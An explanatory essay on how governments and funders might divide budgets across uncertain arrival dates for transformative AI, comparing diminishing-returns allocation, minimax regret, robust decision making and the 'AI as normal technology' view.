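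With logarithmic returns, *f(x) = ln x*, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The next dollar spent on scenario *i* adds *pᵢLᵢ / xᵢ*. If this value were higher for one scenario than for another, the funder could do better by moving money from the second to the first, so the best division makes the value equal for all scenarios. Each scenario's share of the budget is then proportional to *pᵢLᵢ*.

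For example, early, middle and late arrival might have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If leverage is 3, 2 and 1, multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing each by their total of 1.9 gives shares of 47%, 32% and 21%. If leverage is instead 1, 2 and 3, the products are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and the shares become 14%, 29% and 57%. With constant returns, the same funder would put everything on early arrival in the first case and everything on late arrival in the second.

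The late share nearly triples even though the forecast is the same in both cases. Two funders who agree about when AI will arrive could still disagree about most of the budget because they estimate leverage differently. This sensitivity to leverage is a serious weakness in any precise allocation, since the existing leverage estimates are so unreliable.

Spreading limits the loss from misjudging leverage. Suppose a funder adopts the 47/32/21 split, but leverage is really 1, 2 and 3. The right split would have achieved the same result with 31% less money. An even three-way split would waste only about 13% of the budget in that case, and about 5% if leverage is really 3, 2 and 1. A funder that considers the two patterns equally likely should average them, which makes leverage 2 everywhere and the shares 30%, 30% and 40%, the same as the probabilities.

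Logarithmic returns are a convenient assumption that nobody has established for this kind of spending. The assumption also oddly implies that spending nothing on a scenario is infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. If returns follow a square root instead, they diminish more slowly, and shares are proportional to the square of *pᵢLᵢ*. The 47/32/21 split then becomes 61/27/12.

Some projects don't have diminishing returns until they reach a certain size. A half-built railway carries no passengers, and a research institute with one employee may achieve little. A small budget divided among three such projects could produce three failures. It is then better to fund one properly, and to spread the money only when there is enough for several.

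### When work for one date also helps on another

The calculation assumed that money aimed at one scenario is worthless in the others. Greenblatt argues that some of its value does transfer, at least for AI safety work designed for early arrival, and even limited transfer can greatly change the shares.

Suppose a quarter of every dollar spent on early arrival also counts as spending on the middle scenario, and another quarter as spending on the late one. Spending on the middle and late scenarios doesn't count toward early arrival. With the same probabilities and logarithmic returns, the best shares are as follows.

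| Leverage (early, middle, late) | Transfer from early work | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | None | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| 3, 2, 1 | One quarter | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 1, 2, 3 | None | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 1, 2, 3 | One quarter | 29% | 21% | 50% |

Spending 91% of the budget on early arrival also prepares for the late scenario. If a quarter of that work transfers, it is equivalent to spending 23% of the budget on late arrival, slightly more than the late scenario received when nothing transferred. Separate spending on it is therefore unnecessary.

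This is probably the best argument for Greenblatt's position within AI safety, because it holds even if one accepts Ord's broad forecast and strongly diminishing returns. But the rows without transfer apply to a funder whose late-arrival spending goes to power grids or training nurses, and that funder needs to set aside a separate share of the budget for late arrival.

### Who has to do the spreading

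Returns diminish as total spending on a problem grows, no matter which funders the money comes from. The shares in the example are therefore targets for the whole field, and a small funder shouldn't copy them in its own budget.

A hypothetical field spends $70 million on early arrival, $20 million on the middle scenario and $10 million on late arrival. Leverage is 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and no work transfers between scenarios. Early arrival has so much more funding that, despite its higher leverage, the next dollar does about three times as much good on late arrival. A newcomer with $3 million should put all of it into late arrival. If it split the money 47/32/21 for balance, nearly half would go to early arrival, where it would do the least good. A funder trying to reduce its own risk would have reason to split its money, since it would want some success of its own whichever scenario occurred.

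Ord reaches a similar conclusion about people. According to the interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to an influential position over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. Ord told 80,000 Hours that Greenblatt was "doing the right thing" by working on short timelines.

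Specialising makes sense for people even apart from diminishing returns, because skills and contacts take years to build. A civil servant who spends half of each week on urgent AI safety research may end up with neither a senior post nor useful results. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads a project to find an approach to AI safety with stronger guarantees than current methods. The project may be irrelevant if transformative AI arrives next year. But if governments become open to delaying superintelligence in the 2030s, Ord thinks a credible safer route could help persuade them, because they would not have to give up the technology's benefits permanently.

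Specialists can only fill the gaps if they know where the gaps are, but nobody has a reliable count of how much money and work currently goes towards each arrival date. Ord admits that he doesn't know the full portfolio even within AI safety. As a modest start, he suggested listing the projects we would wish somebody had begun today if we turned out to have ten or fifteen years.

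## The case for choosing by regret instead of by forecast

Greenblatt and Ord both weight an option's benefits by the chance that it will be needed, so the plan depends on a number that experts dispute. If a minister consulted both, Ord might give a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years and Greenblatt might give 50%, although Greenblatt's figure is for the automation of AI research. Some planners would instead look for a plan that turns out tolerably whichever forecaster is right.

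### Doubts about the probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes John Maynard Keynes making a similar distinction. Keynes thought the odds could be calculated for roulette, but not for the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention.

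The arrival date of transformative AI seems more like the future price of copper, for which no one can calculate the odds, than like a spin of a roulette wheel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, points out that forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to check their accuracy against. Rewording a survey question without changing the definition can move the median date by ten to fifteen years. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on probabilities or on a model that would supply them.

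One response is to treat the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one outcome isn't a reason to think the odds are equal. The probabilities also depend on how one divides up the future. With two categories, early and late, early arrival gets 50%, but adding a middle category cuts it to 33%.

A small difference in the odds can also reverse a decision. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, it has broken either one cake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. It can carry on, go back for new cakes, or stop to check, which lowers the payoff. If the chance of only one broken cake is 50%, checking has the highest expected value. At 51% the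 robot should carry on, and at 49% it should go back. A robot that doesn't know the height of the stairs has no good reason to choose one of these probabilities over the others.

Many economists reply that anyone who acts has implicitly assigned odds. A funder who puts every dollar into early arrival behaves as if it were fairly likely. Sunstein accepts this but doesn't think it settles much. An observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but those probabilities wouldn't be a reliable forecast.

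### How minimax regret works

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide a decision without probabilities into two steps. The first, which almost everybody accepts, is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The second is to choose among the remaining options, and no rule for doing so is best in every respect.

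Minimax regret is one such rule. Halpern and Leung credit it to the economist Jürg Niehans and the statistician Leonard Savage, whose paper appeared in 1951. Savage is better known for the opposing view, because he later proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximising expected value under some set of personal probabilities.

An option's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best choice for that scenario. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a funder can choose between two kinds of work, and that AI will arrive either early or late.

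| Option | Yield if early | Yield if late | Regret if early | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused work | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Long-horizon work | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

If the funder puts a share *x* of its budget into long-horizon work, its regret is *9x* if AI arrives early and *6(1 − x)* if it arrives late. Raising *x* increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

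*9x = 6(1 − x)*, so *x = 0.4*

The funder should therefore put 40% into long-horizon work and 60% into early-focused work, a split it can calculate without estimating how likely AI is to arrive early or late. This yields 6.4 units if AI arrives early and 4.4 if AI arrives late, which in each case is 3.6 less than the best the funder could have done.

Expected value gives a different answer. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, early-focused work yields *2 + 8p* on average and long-horizon work yields *8 − 7p*. These are equal at *p* = 40%. Above that, the whole budget should go to early-focused work, and below it, to long-horizon work.

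| Chance of early arrival | Best plan by expected value | Average yield of that plan | Average yield of the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All long-horizon | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 40% | Any | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 50% | All early-focused | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 95% | All early-focused | 9.6 | 6.3 |

Ord's 20% and Greenblatt's 50% fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so with these invented yields the minister would have to move the entire budget depending on whom she believed. With the 60/40 split, she doesn't have to choose between them, but she gives up 10% of the average yield if Greenblatt's number is right and 27% if Ord's is. This reason for splitting the budget doesn't depend on diminishing returns, which were the reason Ord's side gave for spreading money, because every dollar in the example does as much good as the last.

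Minimax regret differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the two agree only in special cases, because regret compares an outcome with the best achievable in the same scenario. Suppose early arrival does 10 units of damage that no funder can prevent. Early-focused work then yields 0 in the early scenario and long-horizon work yields −9. Maximin would now put everything into early-focused work, because the early scenario is the worse one however the funder spends its money. The regrets haven't changed, so minimax regret still recommends the 60/40 split. That seems the better answer, because the amount of unavoidable damage doesn't indicate where money helps.

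### What the rule recommends for the climate

Minimax regret has been used more in climate economics than in planning for AI. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies it to two problems at once. Scientists have several credible climate models and no accepted way to weight them. Economists disagree about the discount rate, partly because they cannot predict growth and partly because they disagree about how much we owe future generations.

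The study combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, to get 42 possible states of the world. For each state, it found the cheapest path of emissions cuts, counting both the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. It then calculated the regret for each of these 42 policies, and for doing nothing, in every state. A policy's regret is how much more it would cost than the best policy for that state. The policy with the smallest maximum regret came from a discount rate of 2% under all nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damages. In seven of the nine, it also kept peak warming below 2°C.

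One of the study's illustrations suggests why the answer is so near the low end of the range. With a discount rate of 5%, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output, compared with 0.51% for the best policy. With a rate of 1%, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy 3.5%. Doing too little is a small mistake at 5% and a much larger one at 1%, and the rule guards against the larger mistake. The result therefore depends on where the low end is set. The study chose 1% as a stand-in for zero, where its equations have no solution.

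DeCanio and colleagues also see the rule as a way for people with incompatible views to reach agreement. This may be its most useful property for a foundation's board that can't agree on a forecast. One trustee might be sure AI will arrive early and another sure it won't. Under the 60/40 split, each expects the foundation to fall 3.6 units short of what it could have achieved. Any change that reduced the shortfall one trustee expects would increase the shortfall the other expects.

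Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, recommended trying different policies in different places, both to avoid gross errors and to learn which policies worked. A funder that divides its money between programmes suited to different AI arrival dates also avoids gross errors, but it learns less. It may learn which programmes are well run, but their results won't show when AI is coming, because all the programmes operate in the same world.

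In climate research, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses largest regret to choose policies, with average regret as a milder alternative. But minimising average regret gives the same ranking as maximising expected value with equal odds on every scenario, so the choice again depends on disputed probabilities. In the funder's example, the average regret is 3 for early-focused work and 4.5 for long-horizon work, so the funder would support only early-focused work instead of hedging.

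### An option nobody chooses can change the answer

The main objection to minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. The same example shows this if the funder cannot split its money, perhaps because each option is a single institution. With only the two original options, the rule picks early-focused work because its largest regret is 6, while the other option's is 9.

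Someone now proposes a more ambitious long-horizon programme, which yields nothing if AI arrives early and 12 if it arrives late. This raises the best result in the late scenario from 8 to 12, so the regret of each of the other two options in that scenario rises by 4.

| Option | Yield if early | Yield if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused work | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
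| Long-horizon work | 1 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Ambitious programme | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule now picks the original long-horizon work. The funder has rejected the new proposal, but hearing about it has reversed the funder's choice between the two old ones. Worse, the original long-horizon work does not have the highest expected value under any forecast. Early-focused work does if early arrival is more likely than not, and the ambitious programme does if it is less likely than not.

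Defenders of the rule can say that the proposal was informative because it showed that a funder unprepared for late arrival would miss out on more than anyone had realised. That explains why early-focused work looks worse than before, but not why the funder should respond by choosing an option that isn't the best under any forecast.

Splitting the budget removes the oddity here. The best division is half early-focused work and half the ambitious programme, with a largest regret of 5. But splitting doesn't always remove it. If the third option yielded −1 and 9 instead, it would receive no money, yet adding it would still raise the share for the original long-horizon work from 40% to 47%.

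Halpern and Leung treat this dependence as well known and include the list of options, or "menu", in their definition of regret. The dependence is a practical problem for a ministry because whoever draws up the list can influence the result by adding an ambitious option that will never get funding. A sensible precaution is to remove the rejected options one at a time, recalculate, and be suspicious of any answer that changes.

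### Ignoring the odds and fearing the extremes

A second objection is that the rule ignores information about how likely each scenario is. Even if every expert agreed that early arrival was 95% likely, minimax regret would still put 40% of the budget into long-horizon work and give up about a third of the average yield.

Few people would follow it that far. Sunstein points out that cases with no information about the odds are rare, and that regulators can more often agree on a range. A range is sometimes enough to decide. If everyone puts the probability of early arrival between 50% and 80%, every estimate is above the 40% threshold, and the funder can choose early-focused work without resolving the remaining disagreement.

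If the range includes the threshold, one could calculate the expected regret under every probability in the range and choose the allocation that minimises the largest. But a small change in the range can then change the allocation sharply. The best share for long-horizon work is still 40% with a range of 39% to 80%, but it is zero with a range of 41% to 80%. Raising the lowest forecast anyone takes seriously by two percentage points therefore moves two-fifths of the budget, and the rule was supposed to avoid that kind of sensitivity.

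Halpern and Leung's solution is to give each forecast a weight between 0 and 1, multiply its expected regret by that weight, and minimise the largest result. Suppose one forecast puts early arrival at 80% and another at 20%. With equal weights, long-horizon work gets 40% of the budget. If the second forecast's weight falls to a half, long-horizon work's share drops to 16%, and at a quarter it drops to zero. When only one forecast has any weight, the method is the same as maximising expected value.

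Each forecast's weight depends on how well it has predicted events. If the first had given a 60% chance to some advance in AI that then happened, and the second had given it 30%, the second's weight would fall to a half. This is probably the best repair available, since it starts with caution and reduces it as evidence accumulates. But the two researchers warn that such updating suits only a process whose odds stay the same, like repeated tosses of one coin. AI progress may not be such a process, because investment, regulation and AI's own contribution to research all change its pace.

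The third objection is that the scenario with the highest stakes largely determines the allocation. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which AI never arrives, the economy stagnates, and long-horizon work yields 40 units while early-focused work still yields 2. The long-horizon share jumps from 40% to 81%, even if the scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Now suppose that, instead of adding that scenario, someone raises the yield of early-focused work in the early scenario from 10 to 1,000 because it might prevent human extinction. The long-horizon share falls from 40% to 0.6%. So the rule doesn't reliably favour a hedge, and when extinction is included, it leads to almost the same portfolio as concentrating on early arrival.

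One could exclude unrealistic scenarios, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner requires for worst-case rules in general. But Sunstein, discussing Gardiner, notes that calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability.

Sunstein's own test is less tidy and probably more useful. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones, and what the funder loses by guarding against it. He is writing about maximin, but the questions also apply to minimax regret. He thinks worst-case rules make most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the protection doesn't sacrifice too much. A funder that thinks the odds of early arrival are roughly even gives up a tenth of its average yield for the 60/40 split, which many boards would accept as a form of insurance. At 95% odds, the funder would give up a third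 for the same split, which would be hard to justify.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tries to avoid some of these problems by using regret to examine plans, without relying on a single formula to choose one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method at RAND in 2003. A health ministry deciding whether to expand its nursing schools might use it as follows.

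1. The ministry lists what it cannot predict (the arrival date, how much nursing work machines could do, how fast hospitals would adopt them, how quickly the population ages), what it can control (the number of places, the length of courses, the dates for review) and what it cares about (patients without care, cost, nurses without jobs). It also needs a model that connects these.
2. It runs each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the unknowns, without saying how likely any of them is, and records how the plan performs or how much regret it produces.
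3. It searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. A large expansion might do badly only if AI arrives before 2032 *and* hospitals adopt it within five years.
4. It revises the plan to deal with that weakness, perhaps with shorter courses or a rule for cutting intake once hospitals start to replace staff, and runs the tests again.
5. It compares the surviving plans and asks how likely the remaining failures would have to be before it would choose differently.

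Probabilities are needed only at the end, as thresholds, which are easier to debate than exact estimates. The ministry only has to judge whether the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2032 and hospitals adopt it quickly is above or below some figure, such as 30%. The 40% in the funder's example is the same kind of threshold.

The method's results depend on how accurate its model is. Water planners and climate economists can start from decades of measurements, but nobody has comparable evidence on how transformative AI would change a hospital. The results also depend on which futures the analyst includes, as with minimax regret, although running thousands of them makes it easier to see which assumptions affect the results most.

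Recent writing on AI adopts the method's aims more than its modeling techniques. Sarma and colleagues want strategies that perform reasonably well in several plausible futures, and they separate investments that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways to track AI progress, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which depend on early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which depends on late arrival. Their strategy chapter argues for these conclusions without testing plans in a model.

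Other RAND researchers have made similar proposals for national security. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urges officials, whether bullish or bearish about the technology, to prepare for disruptive events this decade. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options as possible.

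Within AI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a broad range of arrival dates is plausible. It concludes that leading developers need both "anytime" protections, which they could put in place whenever necessary, and basic research that may take years. None of these proposals calculates how much a government should spend on nursing schools or power lines in case AI arrives late. A closer model might be a 2025 study by Jeremy Mangin and colleagues, which applied robust decision making to British state support for nuclear programmes. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites this study.

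### Are "no regret" actions enough?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also applied a similar idea in *What if the timelines are correct?* in March 2025. He listed four kinds of "no regret" actions that he considered useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They were measurement and testing of AI systems by outside organisations, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, more investment in chip factories and electricity generation, and better security at the leading developers.

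He worried that they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He described three stronger measures that might be necessary in that case, each of which could look like a mistake if AI took longer. Much tighter security would make life unpleasant for the companies' staff and slow their work, and the companies might later abandon it. Mandatory testing by third parties before release would add friction and could provoke the kind of backlash that met SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California. Dramatic public warnings about particular misuses could lead people to ignore later warnings if the harm didn't materialise, and could also give attackers ideas.

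Clark left the dilemma open and asked for a wider discussion. His description of mandatory testing as extremely costly deserves some caution, because companies like his would bear much of that cost. He also uses the word "regretful" only for acting on a forecast of early arrival that turns out to be wrong. A fair comparison must also count the regret of a government that leaves testing voluntary and then faces a disaster in 2027.

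Sarma and colleagues argue that if AI arrives early and a country is unprepared, the harm may be severe and obvious. If it arrives in 2050, preparations made in the 2020s may look no worse than an early investment in useful skills. They also note that badly designed rules can protect large companies from small rivals and discourage research, and that the inventions lost this way can't be counted. They warn that the argument from catastrophe, taken to extremes, could justify almost any level of precautionary spending. For dangerous capabilities, they still favor assuming the earlier dates.

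"No regret" is also too strong a term when the budget is fixed. Clark means that the actions would be useful on any of his dates. The technical sense is much stricter and requires an action to be the best use of the money on every date. Suppose a third kind of work in the funder's example yields 5 units whether AI arrives early or late. It is useful in both scenarios, but an even split between the two original options yields 5.5 units if AI arrives early and 5 if it arrives late, so the funder would do at least as well without the third kind of work.

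If that work yielded 6 units in each scenario, the split with the smallest maximum regret would put 75% of the budget into it, 25% into early-focused work, and nothing into the original long-horizon work. So work that is useful whenever transformative AI arrives can sometimes replace a separate hedge, but only if it yields enough, and being useful in both scenarios doesn't guarantee that.

Sunstein describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and other dangers that are merely very bad but up to 90% likely. If the society pays to eliminate even one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the probable dangers. A government that funds every action with a plausible "no regret" label could run out of money in the same way.

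Much of Clark's and RAND's lists is probably affordable, since teams that test AI systems and statisticians who track the labour market should cost little compared with a health service. Chip factories and power stations would cost much more. A country that will need more electricity with or without AI has a strong case for new power stations, but a chip factory built for an AI boom could be a poor investment if the boom doesn't come. Both would also compete for money with schools and hospitals, which appear on neither list. For most of its budget, a government would still have to estimate what each programme yields if AI arrives early and if it arrives late.

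## The case for planning as usual

Those two estimates may be nearly the same. If a country needs thirty years to reorganise its hospitals around a new technology, a nursing school that opens in 2030 will be useful for decades even if transformative AI arrives in 2029. On this view, governments and charities should plan long-horizon programmes much as they would if they did not expect transformative AI.

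Some people plan as usual because they forecast that transformative AI will arrive late. Others hold that even an early arrival would change most people's lives slowly, especially in poor countries. If the second group is right, the arrival date matters much less, and planners don't have to settle the dispute about it.

The illustrative programme with benefits in years 10, 20 and 40 kept 39% of its naive value, assuming that benefits stop as soon as AI arrives. If they instead stop twenty years after arrival, the benefits in years 10 and 20 are safe, because AI would have to be here already to end them. The benefit in year 40 is lost only if AI arrives within twenty years, so it has a 38% chance of surviving. Under the same forecast, the programme therefore keeps 2.38 units out of three, or 79%, and with a forty-year delay it would keep all three.

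A planner should add this delay to a forecast of a laboratory milestone, but a forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense may already include it.

### Why capable systems may change little at first

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades rather than soon after a laboratory builds a sufficiently capable system.

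In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits the process into four stages. Researchers develop methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations, professions and laws adapt, which takes longest. Better methods don't remove the obstacles at the later stages.

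Electricity is the main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they first tried to replace their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity statistics.

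Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

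Software companies face few such restrictions, yet *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that AI hasn't caused mass layoffs there either. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and take responsibility for what they deliver. AI mainly speeds up the coding, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. Even if AI did that third instantly, an engineer could finish only 1.5 times as much in the same time.

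Narayanan gave that estimate in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he also distinguished reliability from accuracy. An AI agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company could safely use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it close to useless for unsupervised work. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

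His evidence on translators is less consistent. The 2025 essay listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses, while the keynote described their employment as more or less stable.

The argument gives planners more time and more warning, but despite its name, it doesn't entitle them to assume that the 2050s will resemble the 2020s. Narayanan expects that people will have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from now, so a metro line that opens in 2036 would spend most of its life in that reorganised economy. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him as expecting gradual progress towards AGI or something very like it over the next few decades.

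### How quickly firms are taking up AI

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Around the end of 2025, 18% had, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper. By July 2026 the figure was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Older figures aren't comparable because the survey asked only about producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

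Firms don't seem to expect a sudden jump in AI use. Between December and May, 20–23% thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Their recent predictions have been good. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed (2026), which was reporting on a government working paper. But in 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%.

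The 22% figure is a share of firms, so a corner shop counts as much as a large bank. Weighting the 18% figure by employment raises it to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that when surveys asked people instead of firms, about 41% said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, shows that agriculture, transport and construction lag behind office-based industries in using AI. That lag matters here because so much long-horizon spending goes into building and transport.

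A rise of four points in eight months isn't obviously slow, since at that pace half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. But a firm counts as a user even if a single employee used AI once to draft a letter. The 2025 essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Profits are a better sign that firms have reorganised their work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of firms reported that AI had affected their earnings at all, no more than before, even though the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but a yes-or-no question can't show whether gains grew at firms that already had some.

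Capability and revenue have risen much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a system to complete it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least sixteen hours, about the longest its tasks can reliably measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News, and more than $40 billion by August 2026, according to *The Business Times*. Customers clearly find AI worth paying for, though $40 billion is still less than a thousandth of the world economy.

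Narayanan and Kapoor answered the capability figures in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough shouldn't count against their view, nor a disappointing model in its favour.

But a rival account fits the same figures. Firms might adopt AI slowly while it only helps with parts of jobs, and then very quickly once it can do whole ones. Both accounts predict modest use and small profits in 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like past technologies. It would be more informative to know whether companies founded around AI are displacing older ones, since a new company has no old way of working to unlearn.

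Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. They describe slow change as the median outcome but haven't tried to estimate the probabilities of the alternatives. A planner needs those estimates to decide how much weight to give the possibility that the thesis is wrong.

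A funder may not need to give the framework much weight for it to change their decision. Suppose a slow programme is twice as good per dollar as a fast one. On the illustrative curve, the fast programme is still the better choice if benefits stop when transformative AI arrives, but the slow one is better if the funder sees more than about a 27% chance that benefits will last another twenty years. A funder who finds Narayanan and Kapoor only half convincing should therefore still adjust much less than the curve alone would suggest.

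### What holds poor countries back

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with the same disease, correctly diagnoses 60, and has drugs for only 40. An AI system that diagnosed all 100 wouldn't allow the clinic to treat any more patients, but twenty more courses of the drug would allow it to treat twenty more. Economists call the shortage of drugs the binding constraint.

Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson apply this idea to whole economies in Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). Development economists disagree about what keeps poor countries poor, so Elsey and Emerson consider what AI would do under each of three explanations.

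If the main problem is geography, meaning tropical disease, heat, poor soil and long distances to ports, AI looks promising. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. AI could speed up work on drugs and vaccines for them, though people would still have to deliver the vaccines. It could also improve weather forecasts and crop breeding. These gains may also improve people's lives without speeding up economic growth. Kenya's mobile money service M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families through bad years, but the evidence that it raised productivity is much weaker.

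If the main problem is bad government, AI could help or harm. A competent tax authority could use it to catch fraud, but software can't make a government collect taxes from its powerful friends. A dictatorship could use AI to watch its opponents more cheaply. Automation could also make rulers less dependent on their citizens' work, and that dependence has often pushed them to govern better.

The third explanation is that poor countries haven't industrialised. Most countries that caught up with richer ones did so by moving farm workers into factories that exported goods made with cheap labour. If AI lets rich countries automate that work, companies will have less reason to build factories abroad. Call centres and data entry, which some economists had hoped would offer another route, are also at risk.

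Elsey and Emerson conclude that the constraints AI is best placed to relax may not be the binding ones. This partly supports planning as usual. If AI supplies diagnoses and drug designs but not nurses, roads or honest officials, programmes that provide these could become more valuable after transformative AI arrives. Similarly, a clinic would benefit more from extra drugs if it could diagnose everyone.

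Yet their account of trade reveals a serious gap in the claim that early arrival would change poor people's lives slowly. A country whose own firms are slow to adopt AI could still lose its export industries because firms abroad adopt it quickly.

Elsey and Emerson also want funders to change what they do. They recommend funding AI tools together with the systems that deliver them, and backing government AI projects only where leaders have shown the will to use them properly. They also want trade policy, access to AI and the mining of minerals for AI hardware on the development agenda. They leave superintelligence aside, so their essay can't show that binding constraints would remain if a system could design cheap clinics and organise the people to run them.

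Sometimes AI does supply what is missing. In a discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025), Häberli described a trial in Ghana of a mathematics tutor that pupils used through WhatsApp. After eight months, pupils with the tutor had gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the others. A quarter of the pupils dropped out, so the result needs caution. Still, a ministry planning twenty years of school spending should probably find out whether the result holds up, however late it expects transformative AI to arrive.

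### Assuming the convenient date

An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, wrote in a personal capacity that AGI timelines made no difference to the daily work of making net distributions more efficient and transparent, because AGI doesn't help with that yet. The employee said that staff closely follow new vaccines, insecticides and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild mosquitoes). The employee also expected AGI to affect the work once it exists.

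Planning as usual is reasonable for someone whose job is to get nets to people who need them this year. It doesn't help a donor choose between nets and something else. It also doesn't carry over to a railway, because most of a net's benefits arrive within a few years and a railway's take longer.

Ord's objection to ministers who assume whichever date suits them applies to charities too. A charity that has never considered early arrival hasn't shown that early arrival is unlikely. Häberli made much the same complaint about people in the effective altruism community who work on other causes as if transformative AI weren't coming. He wanted them to check whether their projects would still make sense if it did come, though not necessarily to move to AI safety.

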